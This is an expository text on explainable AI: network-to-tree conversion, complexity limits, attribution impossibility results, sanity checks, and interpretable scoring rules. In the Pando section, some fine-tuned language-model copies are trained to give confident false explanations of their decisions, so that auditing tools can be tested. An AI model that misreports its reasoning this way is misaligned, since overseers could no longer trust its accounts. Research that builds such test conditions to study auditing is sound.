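We can replace the network with two tests, whether x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1 and whether x₁ is greater than x₂. If both are true, both units are on and the output simplifies to x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. If only the first is true, the output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2. If only the second is true, it is x₂ − x₁, and if neither is, it is 0. The result is a decision tree with four leaves, each holding a weighted sum.

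*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) does the same for networks with many layers. Once we know which units in the first layer are on, each unit in the second layer tests a weighted sum of the original inputs, so we can write its test as the next question in the tree. We continue until we reach the output. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network. Unlike the tree made from a forest, this one stays fairly close to the original procedure, since each test checks whether one unit is on.

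Aytekin also tried the conversion on a network with 13 parameters that had learned to approximate y = x² from examples between −2.5 and 2.5. The full tree had 16 leaves, but many were unreachable because they required contradictory conditions, such as x being both below −1.16 and above 0.32. The five remaining leaves each give a linear formula for the output, and together they show exactly what the network learned. Unlike y = x², the pieces are not symmetrical around zero. Above x = 1 the output is always 3.47x − 2.83, so for x = 10 the network returns about 32 instead of 100. Near x = 0.11 it returns about −0.23, although a square is never negative. Anyone who knows school algebra can check all this by hand, so the conversion turned this network into a white box.

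The tree for a larger network can be too big to read. A tree that tests every unit can have two branches for each, so M units can produce 2^M leaves. Aytekin calculates that a first layer with 64 units already leads to at least 2^64 branches, and admits that this is intractable, though pruning may help. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, take advantage of the same growth to store an enormous tree in a small network.

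Geometry puts a tighter limit on the number of leaves that inputs can actually reach. Take a network with 10 inputs, one layer of 20 hidden units and one output. It has 241 parameters: 200 weights into the hidden units, 20 constants for those units, 20 weights out of them and one final constant. Each hidden unit switches on or off across a flat boundary in the ten-dimensional space of inputs. The largest number of regions that n flat cuts can make in d dimensions is

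C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Three straight lines, for example, divide a sheet of paper into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces. For 20 cuts in 10 dimensions the sum is 616,666.

Within each region the network computes one weighted sum, with ten weights and a constant, so a complete list would contain almost 6.8 million numbers to describe a network with 241 parameters. Reading one region a minute, day and night, would take about 14 months. The people in a bank's files will fall in only some of the regions, but 10,000 applicants could still be spread over thousands of them. A list limited to those regions would leave out what the network does with applicants who fall outside them.

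The individual tests are also hard to read. An ordinary decision tree compares one input with a threshold, while a tree made from a network tests a weighted sum of many inputs. Monke, Fresz and colleagues present a faster converter in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), which also handles networks for images and sequences. They concede that the resulting trees may be too complex to understand and that the method may not scale to image tasks. Aytekin claims in the abstract that an equivalent tree exists for any activation function, but for a smooth function, which has no sharp switching point, the tree has infinitely many branches even if the network has a single unit. Monke and colleagues approximate smooth functions with straight pieces, so their trees for those networks are not exact.

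### The complexity gap

A decision tree is only one way to describe a function, and a poor choice of form can make a simple function look complicated. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) looks for results that hold for every form of description. He measures a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. The rule "flag anyone with three or more arrests" has low complexity, even though a table of its results for a million people would be long. The choice of programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, because a programmer can put a translator from one language to the other at the front of the program.

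An explanation, for Rao, is a function g that approximates the model f and is simple enough for people to interpret. The complexity gap theorem then states that if

K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, there is at least one input x for which f(x) ≠ g(x).

Suppose g agreed with f on every input. Then f and g would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. So K(f) could not be greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

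This result is the mathematical version of Rudin's claim that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. It adds little to the definitions it starts from, and guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one input. For example, a model with ten yes-or-no inputs might follow a simple rule in 1,023 of its 1,024 cases and make an exception in the other. An explanation that leaves out the exception is shorter, and wrong only in that case.

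Counting gives a better idea of how common large gaps are. Ten binary inputs can be combined in 1,024 ways, and a yes-or-no function gives an answer for each, so there are 2^1024 such functions. There are fewer than 2^101 programs of 100 bits or less, and each computes at most one function. So the chance that a function picked at random has a description that short is less than one in 2^923.

Allowing approximate descriptions would not help much. Rao bounds the probability that a given description matches a random function in at least three quarters of the cases, and with 1,024 cases this probability is at most e^−128. Even after multiplying by the number of descriptions, the chance that any of them matches that many cases is less than one in 2^83. Rao claims the same result for descriptions almost as long as the full table of answers, but it does not hold for them. A program of little more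 than 600 bits could store the correct answers for 600 of the 1,024 cases and answer "no" in the rest. It would be right in about half of the other 424 cases, and so in roughly 79% of all cases.

These results are hard to apply to a trained model, because trained models are not random functions. Engineers train a model on data that they expect to contain patterns, and a model that predicts well on new cases has usually learned some of them. The counting argument shows that most possible functions have no short description, but we can infer little from this about the unusual ones that training produces.

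The size of a model's file gives only an upper limit on the model's complexity. The network with 241 parameters, stored at 32 bits each, needs 7,712 bits plus a short program to run it, so its complexity cannot be much higher than that. It could be much lower if, for example, the weights happened to implement "approve anyone who meets two of these three conditions". The same is true of a network with billions of weights. There is no general way to find the true figure, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for every function. Finding a short exact description shows that the complexity is low, but failing to find one does not show that it is high, because the researcher may have missed it.

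Rao also treats a short program as an interpretable one, which is not always true. The programs that scramble passwords are short and public, yet nobody can tell from reading one what it will do to a given word. A railway timetable contains a lot of information, but passengers read it easily. If readability depends on how a description is organised as well as on its length, an engineer could turn a black box into a white box without making it shorter. The theorem does not rule this out, since it applies only to explanations that are simpler than the model.

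If the shortest program for a model is longer than anything a person can take in, every explanation a person can take in differs from the model on some input. This condition is very plausible for a large language model, since it can reproduce millions of separate facts, but may well be false for a credit score based on a dozen numbers.

### Why local explanations can be simpler

An explanation of a single decision only has to match the model on inputs close to that case. Rao proves that the best local explanation of a given complexity is at least as accurate there as the best global one, because any explanation that is accurate everywhere is also accurate near the case.

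An explanation that only has to hold near one applicant is often much simpler than the model. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than L when the input moves by one unit, and we can tolerate an error of δ. Then a single number is accurate enough within a distance of δ/L from the applicant. To cover the whole space this way, we would divide it into small boxes and record a number for each. With ten boxes along each side, that takes 100 boxes for two inputs and ten billion for ten inputs. Other descriptions may be shorter, but this one shows why the number of inputs matters so much. Rao gives a more hopeful result for data in a thousand dimensions that lie close to a ten-dimensional surface. In that case, the number of boxes grows with the ten dimensions, not the thousand.

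Rao also claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size. The proof is sound when one number fits the whole neighbourhood. For larger neighbourhoods, it divides the neighbourhood into parts and uses a program that returns the right value for each part, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those values.

With ReLU networks we can do better than a single number. For one applicant, the network with 241 parameters equals a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a constant, and the same formula is exact for everyone in the same region. Twenty tests, one per hidden unit, define the region's boundary. A person can therefore check an explanation of one decision, even though she could never go through all 616,666 regions.

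The region where the simple explanation holds may be so small that a modest pay rise takes the applicant out of it, and the weights then no longer apply. The single-number explanation has a more basic fault, because "People very similar to you score about 0.7" may be perfectly accurate without telling the applicant why.

### What attributions can hide

Feature attributions such as SHAP are the most widely used local explanations. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for an important class of methods the attributions may not help a user predict what the model will do if an input changes. The class includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input b, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. Along the way it measures how steeply the output f responds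 to each feature j, and it averages these slopes and multiplies by the distance travelled:

attribution of j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the line

SHAP also uses a baseline, usually the whole training set.

The proof relies on two properties that both methods have, completeness and linearity. An attribution method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

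Linearity rules out the full version of SHAP, which gave the district some credit in the arrests example even though the model ignores the district. It still allows the shortcut that treats inputs as independent.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's problem as a hypothesis test. She wants to know which of two things the model does near this case, for example whether the score rises or falls as income goes up. She sees only the attribution. She may use any rule she likes to reach a conclusion, including one that involves tossing a coin. Her specificity is the probability that she accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and her sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Both figures refer to the worst case, meaning the model on which her rule does worst. The theorem is that for every complete and linear method, and every rule,

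specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on each, for a total of 1, while a perfect test would total 2.

A model with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the applicant's value be 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x
g(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, and 3 − 2x after that

Both models, f and g, return 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so by completeness the attribution is 1 − 0 = 1 in both cases. But near the applicant, f rises and g falls. Increasing her value to 1.1 raises her score to 1.1 under f and lowers it to 0.8 under g. A user who sees an attribution of 1 cannot tell which model produced it. If the user concludes "rising" with probability p, the conclusion is right with probability p when the model is f and 1 − p when it is g, and these probabilities always add up to 1.

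The general proof uses the same trick. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the case however they like, then bend the model somewhere else until the attribution reaches any number they choose. This requires the baseline to include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, because otherwise there is nowhere to bend the model. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to contain the bent versions. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and their attributions do reveal the direction of change.

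So a positive attribution does not mean that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a zero attribution does not mean that the model ignores the feature. People do make these inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

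A worst-case theorem does not establish how often the methods fail on ordinary models, which may rarely bend like g. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the attributions could predict which way the output would move, or whether it would move much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain derivatives did much better on some of the tables, but not on the images.

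The results for tables are more worrying than those for images, because applicants and doctors do ask what would happen if one number changed. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, and few people need to know what one pixel does. A user who also knows something about the model, such as that its designers forced the score to rise with income, is better off than the user in the theorem. And an attribution of 1 is a correct answer to the different question of how much higher this applicant's score is than the baseline.

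Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. In the one-feature example, running the model at 1 and at 1.1 answers the question. To test whether a model responds to a watermark, a user can try many random versions of it. If the output cannot change too abruptly, any real response must extend over a range of values, and enough random trials will land in that range. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and would never label an insensitive model as sensitive. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works best for narrow questions. It also requires access to the model, which a refused applicant usually does not have.

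### When attributions are exact

Completeness and linearity also lead to a positive result about additive models. A model is additive if its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Linearity implies that feature j gets the attribution it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. Completeness implies that this attribution is the difference between fⱼ at the person's value and its average on the baseline. So the method recovers every term exactly, apart from a constant. If a score is 3x₁ + x₂² and the baseline is zero, an applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 gets attributions of 3 and 4, which are the two terms of her score.

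This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, even though f and g in the one-feature example are both additive. The attribution of 1 correctly gives each curve's height at one point, but the user asked about the slope. Attributions for applicants at 0.9 and 1.1 would show that one curve rises and the other falls. With enough applicants, the user could plot attribution against value for each feature and trace the shape of every function in the model.

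The guarantee no longer holds when features interact. Suppose one model outputs the product of its two inputs, x₁x₂, and another outputs their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. With a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 1, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each feature 0.5 in both models. If the second input then drops to 0, the product falls to 0 and the average falls to 0.5. The attributions are exact for the average because it is additive, but they don't show the interaction in the product.

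The result is more useful when a lender keeps an additive model secret than when it publishes the model. An auditor who knows that the secret model is additive, and who can get attributions for enough applicants, could reconstruct the whole formula up to a constant. A published additive model with a few features hardly needs explaining, since anyone can read its terms.

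## Tests on models whose true workings are known

A model that anyone can read is useful for testing explanation methods because the tester already knows how it works. Nobody knows this for a large network, so nobody can directly score how faithful an explanation of it is.

To test an explanation method, some researchers scramble a network's weights, so that it loses everything it learned, and check whether the explanation changes. Others try the method on models simple enough to read, or train a network to follow a rule they chose and check whether the explanations reveal it.

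### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. After each replacement, they made new saliency maps for the same images. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a map that described what the trained network had learned should change.

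The plain derivative maps changed, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which takes derivatives at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network, produced the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network.

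In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against "bird", were scrambled almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the picture is a white digit on black and the baseline is all black, every background pixel scores zero whatever the network computes, so the digit shows up in the map even when the weights are random.

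Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence, and an analyst could easily have taken its map for a sensible explanation.

A map that stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned cannot describe what the network learned. Passing the test by changing is much weaker evidence that a map is faithful. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because different weights would give different speckle.

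A method's failure can also depend on the images used in the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version with several objects in each image, in which one network learned to name a digit and another to name a shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from the maps of a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, a map of the evidence and a map of the outlines may look similar, which would explain why the original test could not distinguish them.

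Researchers have since run similar checks on methods for interpreting language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance, and it didn't correct for this.

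The paper reports a similar problem with probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input, to find out whether those numbers contain some piece of information. In BERT, a language model, probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. The researchers then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. They estimated how often a random network would do as well as the real one:

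p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (number of random copies + 1)

By this test, no layer of the real BERT did significantly better than the random copies, presumably because a word like "awful" can be detected in the activations whatever the weights are. The test takes fairly little compute, because 20 random copies are enough for p to fall as low as 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

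Some findings held up in the comparison. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies, though the margin was smaller than it had been over a trivial baseline. In Pythia-160m, a small open language model, probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations for their names. They explained about 45% of the variation using only the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word before the first layer. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did clearly better than that by the end of the network. The embeddings were also trained, so this comparison measures only what the later layers add.

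### Readable features in random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce the activations of one layer of another network. It passes them through a much wider hidden layer in which only a few units can be active at once. Researchers call these hidden units features, and hope that each will stand for one recognisable thing, such as legal language or the names of cities.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia transformer language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some with their trained weights and some with random ones. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description of what activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in further texts were the ones that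 activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions of features from random networks were often about as useful as those from trained ones. The trained networks had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

The scoring method does not rate everything as readable. Scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the embedding with fresh random noise each time a word appeared. A random network still passes on information about the input word, and its features mostly responded to one word or a few. "This unit responds to the word Tuesday" may therefore be a true description of a unit in a random network. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular words.

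Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average readability score is not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder's features reflect anything the network learned. Anyone who cites such a score as evidence needs to report the score for a random network as well. Heap and colleagues still allow that autoencoders can find real structure in trained models. They cite a chess experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

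### Treating explanations as estimates

Random baselines remove some false discoveries, but they cannot help a researcher choose between two explanations that both beat the baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network they want to answer, which forms of explanation they are considering, and how they measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

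L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the gap between the two answers.

Several explanations may tie for the lowest error. Suppose a network approves applicants who have repaid a loan. It copies this fact to two internal units, A and B, and approves the applicant if either unit is on. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every decision correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Choosing the shortest explanation rules out the true one, which mentions both units.

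Researchers can settle this by taking an applicant who has never repaid a loan and switching A on by hand. The network then approves her, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts a refusal. Switching on B instead refutes the explanation that mentions only A.

In a network this small, it is obvious which units to switch. The paper concedes that in large networks, where a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the rival explanations. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of picking one. Researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but readers could see this if researchers had to declare their questions.

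### Explaining models that are already readable

Testers can also run LIME or SHAP on a model they understand, as if it were a black box, and check the explanation against the model's rule. Researchers have used linear models, decision trees and small networks with hand-set weights for this. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes this test in a catalogue of evaluation methods.

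In one large comparison, researchers fitted 35 readable models to 14 public datasets and checked whether explanations gave the highest ranks to the features that mattered most in the models. The top-ranked features from LIME and SHAP were usually relevant, but both methods often missed other relevant features, and their full rankings matched the models' only loosely. SHAP did very well on decision trees and poorly on weighted sums. LIME did better than SHAP on weighted sums but badly on naive Bayes models, in which a feature's effect can follow a curve, which the weighted sum that LIME fits describes poorly.

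The comparison also included a method that imitates the model with a random forest. The researchers tuned the forest until it reproduced the models' outputs fairly well, but it still often picked the wrong features. So in ordinary use, as in the invented case of the district rule, a surrogate can have high fidelity without being faithful.

Even with a readable model, testers have to decide what the right answer is. Consider a credit score of

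3 × (years in current job) + 2 × (number of bank accounts)

for a population that averages four years and two accounts. An applicant has been in her job for four years and has seven accounts. SHAP gives her job 3 × (4 − 4) = 0 and her accounts 2 × (7 − 2) = 10. The researchers took the largest weights as the right answer, which would put the job first. SHAP puts the accounts first, and they are indeed the reason she scores above average. Some of SHAP's low marks on weighted sums therefore come from marking it on a question it does not try to answer.

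The test also uses the models that least need explaining. Failure on a short weighted sum is a reason to doubt a method, but a method that succeeds there may still fail on a network with millions of weights.

### Planting a rule in a language model

Planting a rule in a much larger model gives testers a known answer to check explanations against. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, by training them further on new examples. Each copy learned to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts about a case. In one scenario, the model decided whether to buy a car, given facts such as its price, colour and horsepower. The other scenarios were choosing a film and judging whether a request to an AI system violated policy.

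The researchers generated a random decision tree for each copy, using one to four of the ten facts, and trained the copy on 100,000 examples of the tree's decisions. They kept only copies that matched the tree on more than 95% of new cases. The training examples used about a thousand different wordings and the tests used different ones, so a copy could not succeed by memorising phrases.

Zhong and colleagues wanted to separate what a tool reveals about a model from what an auditor could learn by asking the model. They trained a third of the copies to explain their decisions truthfully, for example "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70". They trained another third to give confident explanations that cited only facts the rule never uses, and the rest to give decisions without explanations.

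They also proved a limit on how much a tool can help. Let I be the information that the tool's output adds about the model's decision on a new case, beyond what the auditor already has from the example decisions, the model's own explanation and the case itself. The tool can then raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(I/2)

If the model has already explained its rule fully and truthfully, I is zero and no tool can help. A benchmark that lets auditors ask the model for its rule could therefore make a good tool look useless, or give a tool credit for what the model said.

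The auditor was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 received ten randomly chosen cases with the copy's decisions and, in most tests, one tool's output for the same cases. It then produced a written guess at the copy's rule, which GPT-4.1 applied to 90 other cases. The score is the percentage of those 90 cases on which GPT-4.1's decisions matched the copy's.

Two of the tools were feature attributions based on gradients (derivatives). The simpler one measured how strongly small changes in the words for each fact would shift the copy between "yes" and "no". The other, relevance patching, modifies the rules for working backwards through the network. Another tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to its intermediate layers to show which words score highest at each layer. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which is meant to follow a decision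 through the network's internal features.

| What the auditor saw besides ten decisions | Copies that gave no explanation | Copies that explained truthfully | Copies that explained falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Simple gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
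| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the copies explained themselves truthfully, reading their explanations worked best. When they gave false explanations or none, the gradient methods scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the ten decisions alone, and the other tools did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues write that the other tools stayed within about one point of that baseline, but circuit tracing fell 2.3 points below it for the truthful copies. That drop may be noise, since the 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way.

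The gains are also modest compared with the results of an ordinary program the researchers wrote, which did not use the model's internals. It generated many decision trees, kept those consistent with the ten decisions, and predicted each new case by a vote among them. It scored 77.1% on the copies that gave no explanation and 78.5% on those that gave false ones, and the second score is almost the same as that of relevance patching. But the program's design relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real system would not know.

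Relevance patching was much better at identifying which facts mattered than at revealing the whole rule. The researchers scored the identified facts with F1, which combines the share of named facts that belonged to the rule with the share of the rule's facts that the auditor named. For copies that gave no explanation, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. For rules with four facts, F1 rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy on new decisions rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. The auditor often identified price as relevant but not the price at which the decision changed.

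### Why most of the tools failed

Zhong and colleagues argue that most of the tools detected how the model represents a case, while the gradient methods detected how it reaches a decision. A network that processes a car advertisement represents the colour whether or not colour affects its decision. A tool that shows strong activity for "colour" may therefore describe the network accurately without helping anyone find the rule behind its decisions.

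They tested this on the car models by working out what made a tool's score for a fact high or low. For relevance patching, about 56% of the variation in scores came from whether the fact belonged to the rule, and 3% came from which fact it was. For the logit lens, the figures were 2% and 47%, so it gave some facts high scores almost regardless of the rule.

The account fits the logit lens well but doesn't fully explain the sparse autoencoders. When the researchers used gradients to choose the autoencoder's features, the scores depended on neither. The researchers suggest that the features do not break the gradient down well. The autoencoders may also have been out of date. They came from a public collection built for Gemma 2 before anyone planted these rules, so a planted rule may have had no feature of its own. A fairer test would train new autoencoders on the fine-tuned copies.

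Circuit tracing may have failed for a different reason. The traces were so long that the researchers filtered and cut them to about 200,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-5.1 may have had a correct account but been unable to use it. The analysis of the scores does not cover circuit tracing, so it doesn't settle this.

A lack of clever auditor designs does not fully explain the benchmark results. The researchers had an AI coding agent try 78 variations over about 25 hours, and its best version beat relevance patching by only one or two points. The agent discarded more than 45 attempts, including some that used autoencoder features, attention weights or hidden states.

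Gemma 2 2B is much smaller than the models that companies now deploy, and the rules were simple, with clearly labelled inputs. A real model's decision might depend on something that no single phrase in the input expresses. The auditor also had to use the ten cases it was given, whereas a human investigator would choose revealing ones. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such a favourable setting are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. This is a reasonable warning, but it does not strictly follow, because light fine-tuning may store a rule differently from the long original training. Tools built to find widely used concepts could do better on behaviour learned during that original training.

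A planted rule also doesn't fully describe a copy's computation. The researchers know which decisions each copy makes and which facts those decisions depend on, but they do not claim that the copy works through a decision tree internally. Two copies might follow the same rule by different steps. Researchers can therefore use Pando to show that an explanation names the wrong facts, but not to check an account of how the network combines the facts.

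### Deleting what an explanation marks as important

Most models in use have no planted rule, so researchers often test an explanation by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how much the model's output changes. The abstract of a NeurIPS workshop talk, *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, defines faithfulness as a match between a feature's importance score and the change in output when that feature is removed.

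Deleting part of an input can produce an input unlike any in the model's training data. If a tester covers a dog's head with a grey square and the classifier no longer outputs "dog", the head may have been important, or the unfamiliar grey square may itself have changed the output. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) identifies this as a weakness of tests that do not retrain the model.

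Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every image with grey, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with grey squares, the squares should no longer be unfamiliar input. If accuracy falls, the deleted pixels contained information that the remaining ones could not replace.

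This takes a lot of computing, because every method needs a new network at each level of deletion, and Hooker and colleagues trained each one five times. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels with three repeats, or 120 training runs. It uses CIFAR-10, a set of small images, because ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, would have taken too much computing. Integrated Gradients did badly in this experiment, although it satisfies mathematical conditions such as completeness.

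Retraining also changes what the test measures. If the model that flags anyone with three or more prior arrests is always correct, setting everyone's arrests to zero makes it flag nobody, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A new model trained without the arrests can use the district instead and still get 90%. The retraining test therefore makes the arrests look far less important, even though they were the only thing the original model used. If everyone in district A had at least three arrests and nobody in B did, the new model would be as accurate as the original, and the test would give no credit to an explanation that was exactly right.

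Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. *GANMEX* (2020) makes a related objection, that retrained networks show more about which features are useful in the dataset than about which ones a particular network uses. A bank explaining the model it used last week cannot rely on evidence about models it trained afterwards.

The smoothness of a saliency map can also affect its score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports that, on CIFAR-10, deleting pixels selected using Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not reduce accuracy until 70% were gone. Accuracy fell sooner with GradCAM, which produces smooth patches. The researchers suspected that smoothness was helping, so they smoothed the maps from their own method, and its results became similar to GradCAM's.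 Deleting a solid patch probably removes more information, because a network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours. Smoothing may therefore raise a method's score without making it describe the network better.

### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their everyday work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) summarises the argument that users of these methods have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, if any.

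Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. For the applicant with four years in her job and seven bank accounts, a weighted sum fitted near her case, as in LIME, would give years in the job a weight of 3 and bank accounts a weight of 2. SHAP gives them values of 0 and 10. The weights show how much one more year or one more account would raise her score, while the SHAP values show how much each feature contributes to her score being above average. A lender who shows her both sets of numbers under the heading "importance" will confuse her.

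Many disagreements are harder to resolve because nobody can read the model and check. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) find no agreed criteria for evaluating explanations and warn that the quality of the model being explained can skew the results.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* describes a way to train models partly to make explanation methods agree. This could spare engineers some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its derivative both kept showing the outline of the bird after the researchers randomised much of the network. The two methods agreed because both multiply by the picture.

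## Models built to be transparent

A model that is transparent by design doesn't need a separate explanation method, so the problem of conflicting explanations from different methods doesn't arise. But restricting a model's form may make it less accurate, because the rule that best fits the data may not have the permitted form. Some designs also make only the last step of the computation readable, so the visible reasons may not be the ones that produced the output.

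### Short rules for court and credit records

Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages, debts and past convictions. On such data, she writes, neural networks and random forests often do no better than much simpler models if the data has been carefully prepared. She points out that DARPA, the American defence research agency, illustrated the supposed trade-off in a call for proposals with a chart that had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

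One of her examples is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS found it in records from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
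4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and false alarms, although COMPAS uses far more information. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking them individually. It found the best list for these data in under a minute.

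The rule list matches COMPAS's accuracy, which shows that a court could give up a secret formula without losing accuracy. This is weaker evidence that a court could give up a complicated formula, because COMPAS may not be complicated. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Testing whether complexity helps requires comparisons with models such as forests. Rudin cites two earlier studies, one of them her own, in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

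A related algorithm, RiskSLIM, produces scoring systems whose points can be added up by hand. One of them predicts arrest within three years from five facts, each of which adds or subtracts one point. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, 1 means 50%, and 4 means 95.3%. The risk is 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)), so each additional point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained much more by reading its models and correcting the faults it noticed in the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered a readable model that did as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Much of this evidence comes from her own projects, and she admits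 that readable models can take more expertise and computing to build.

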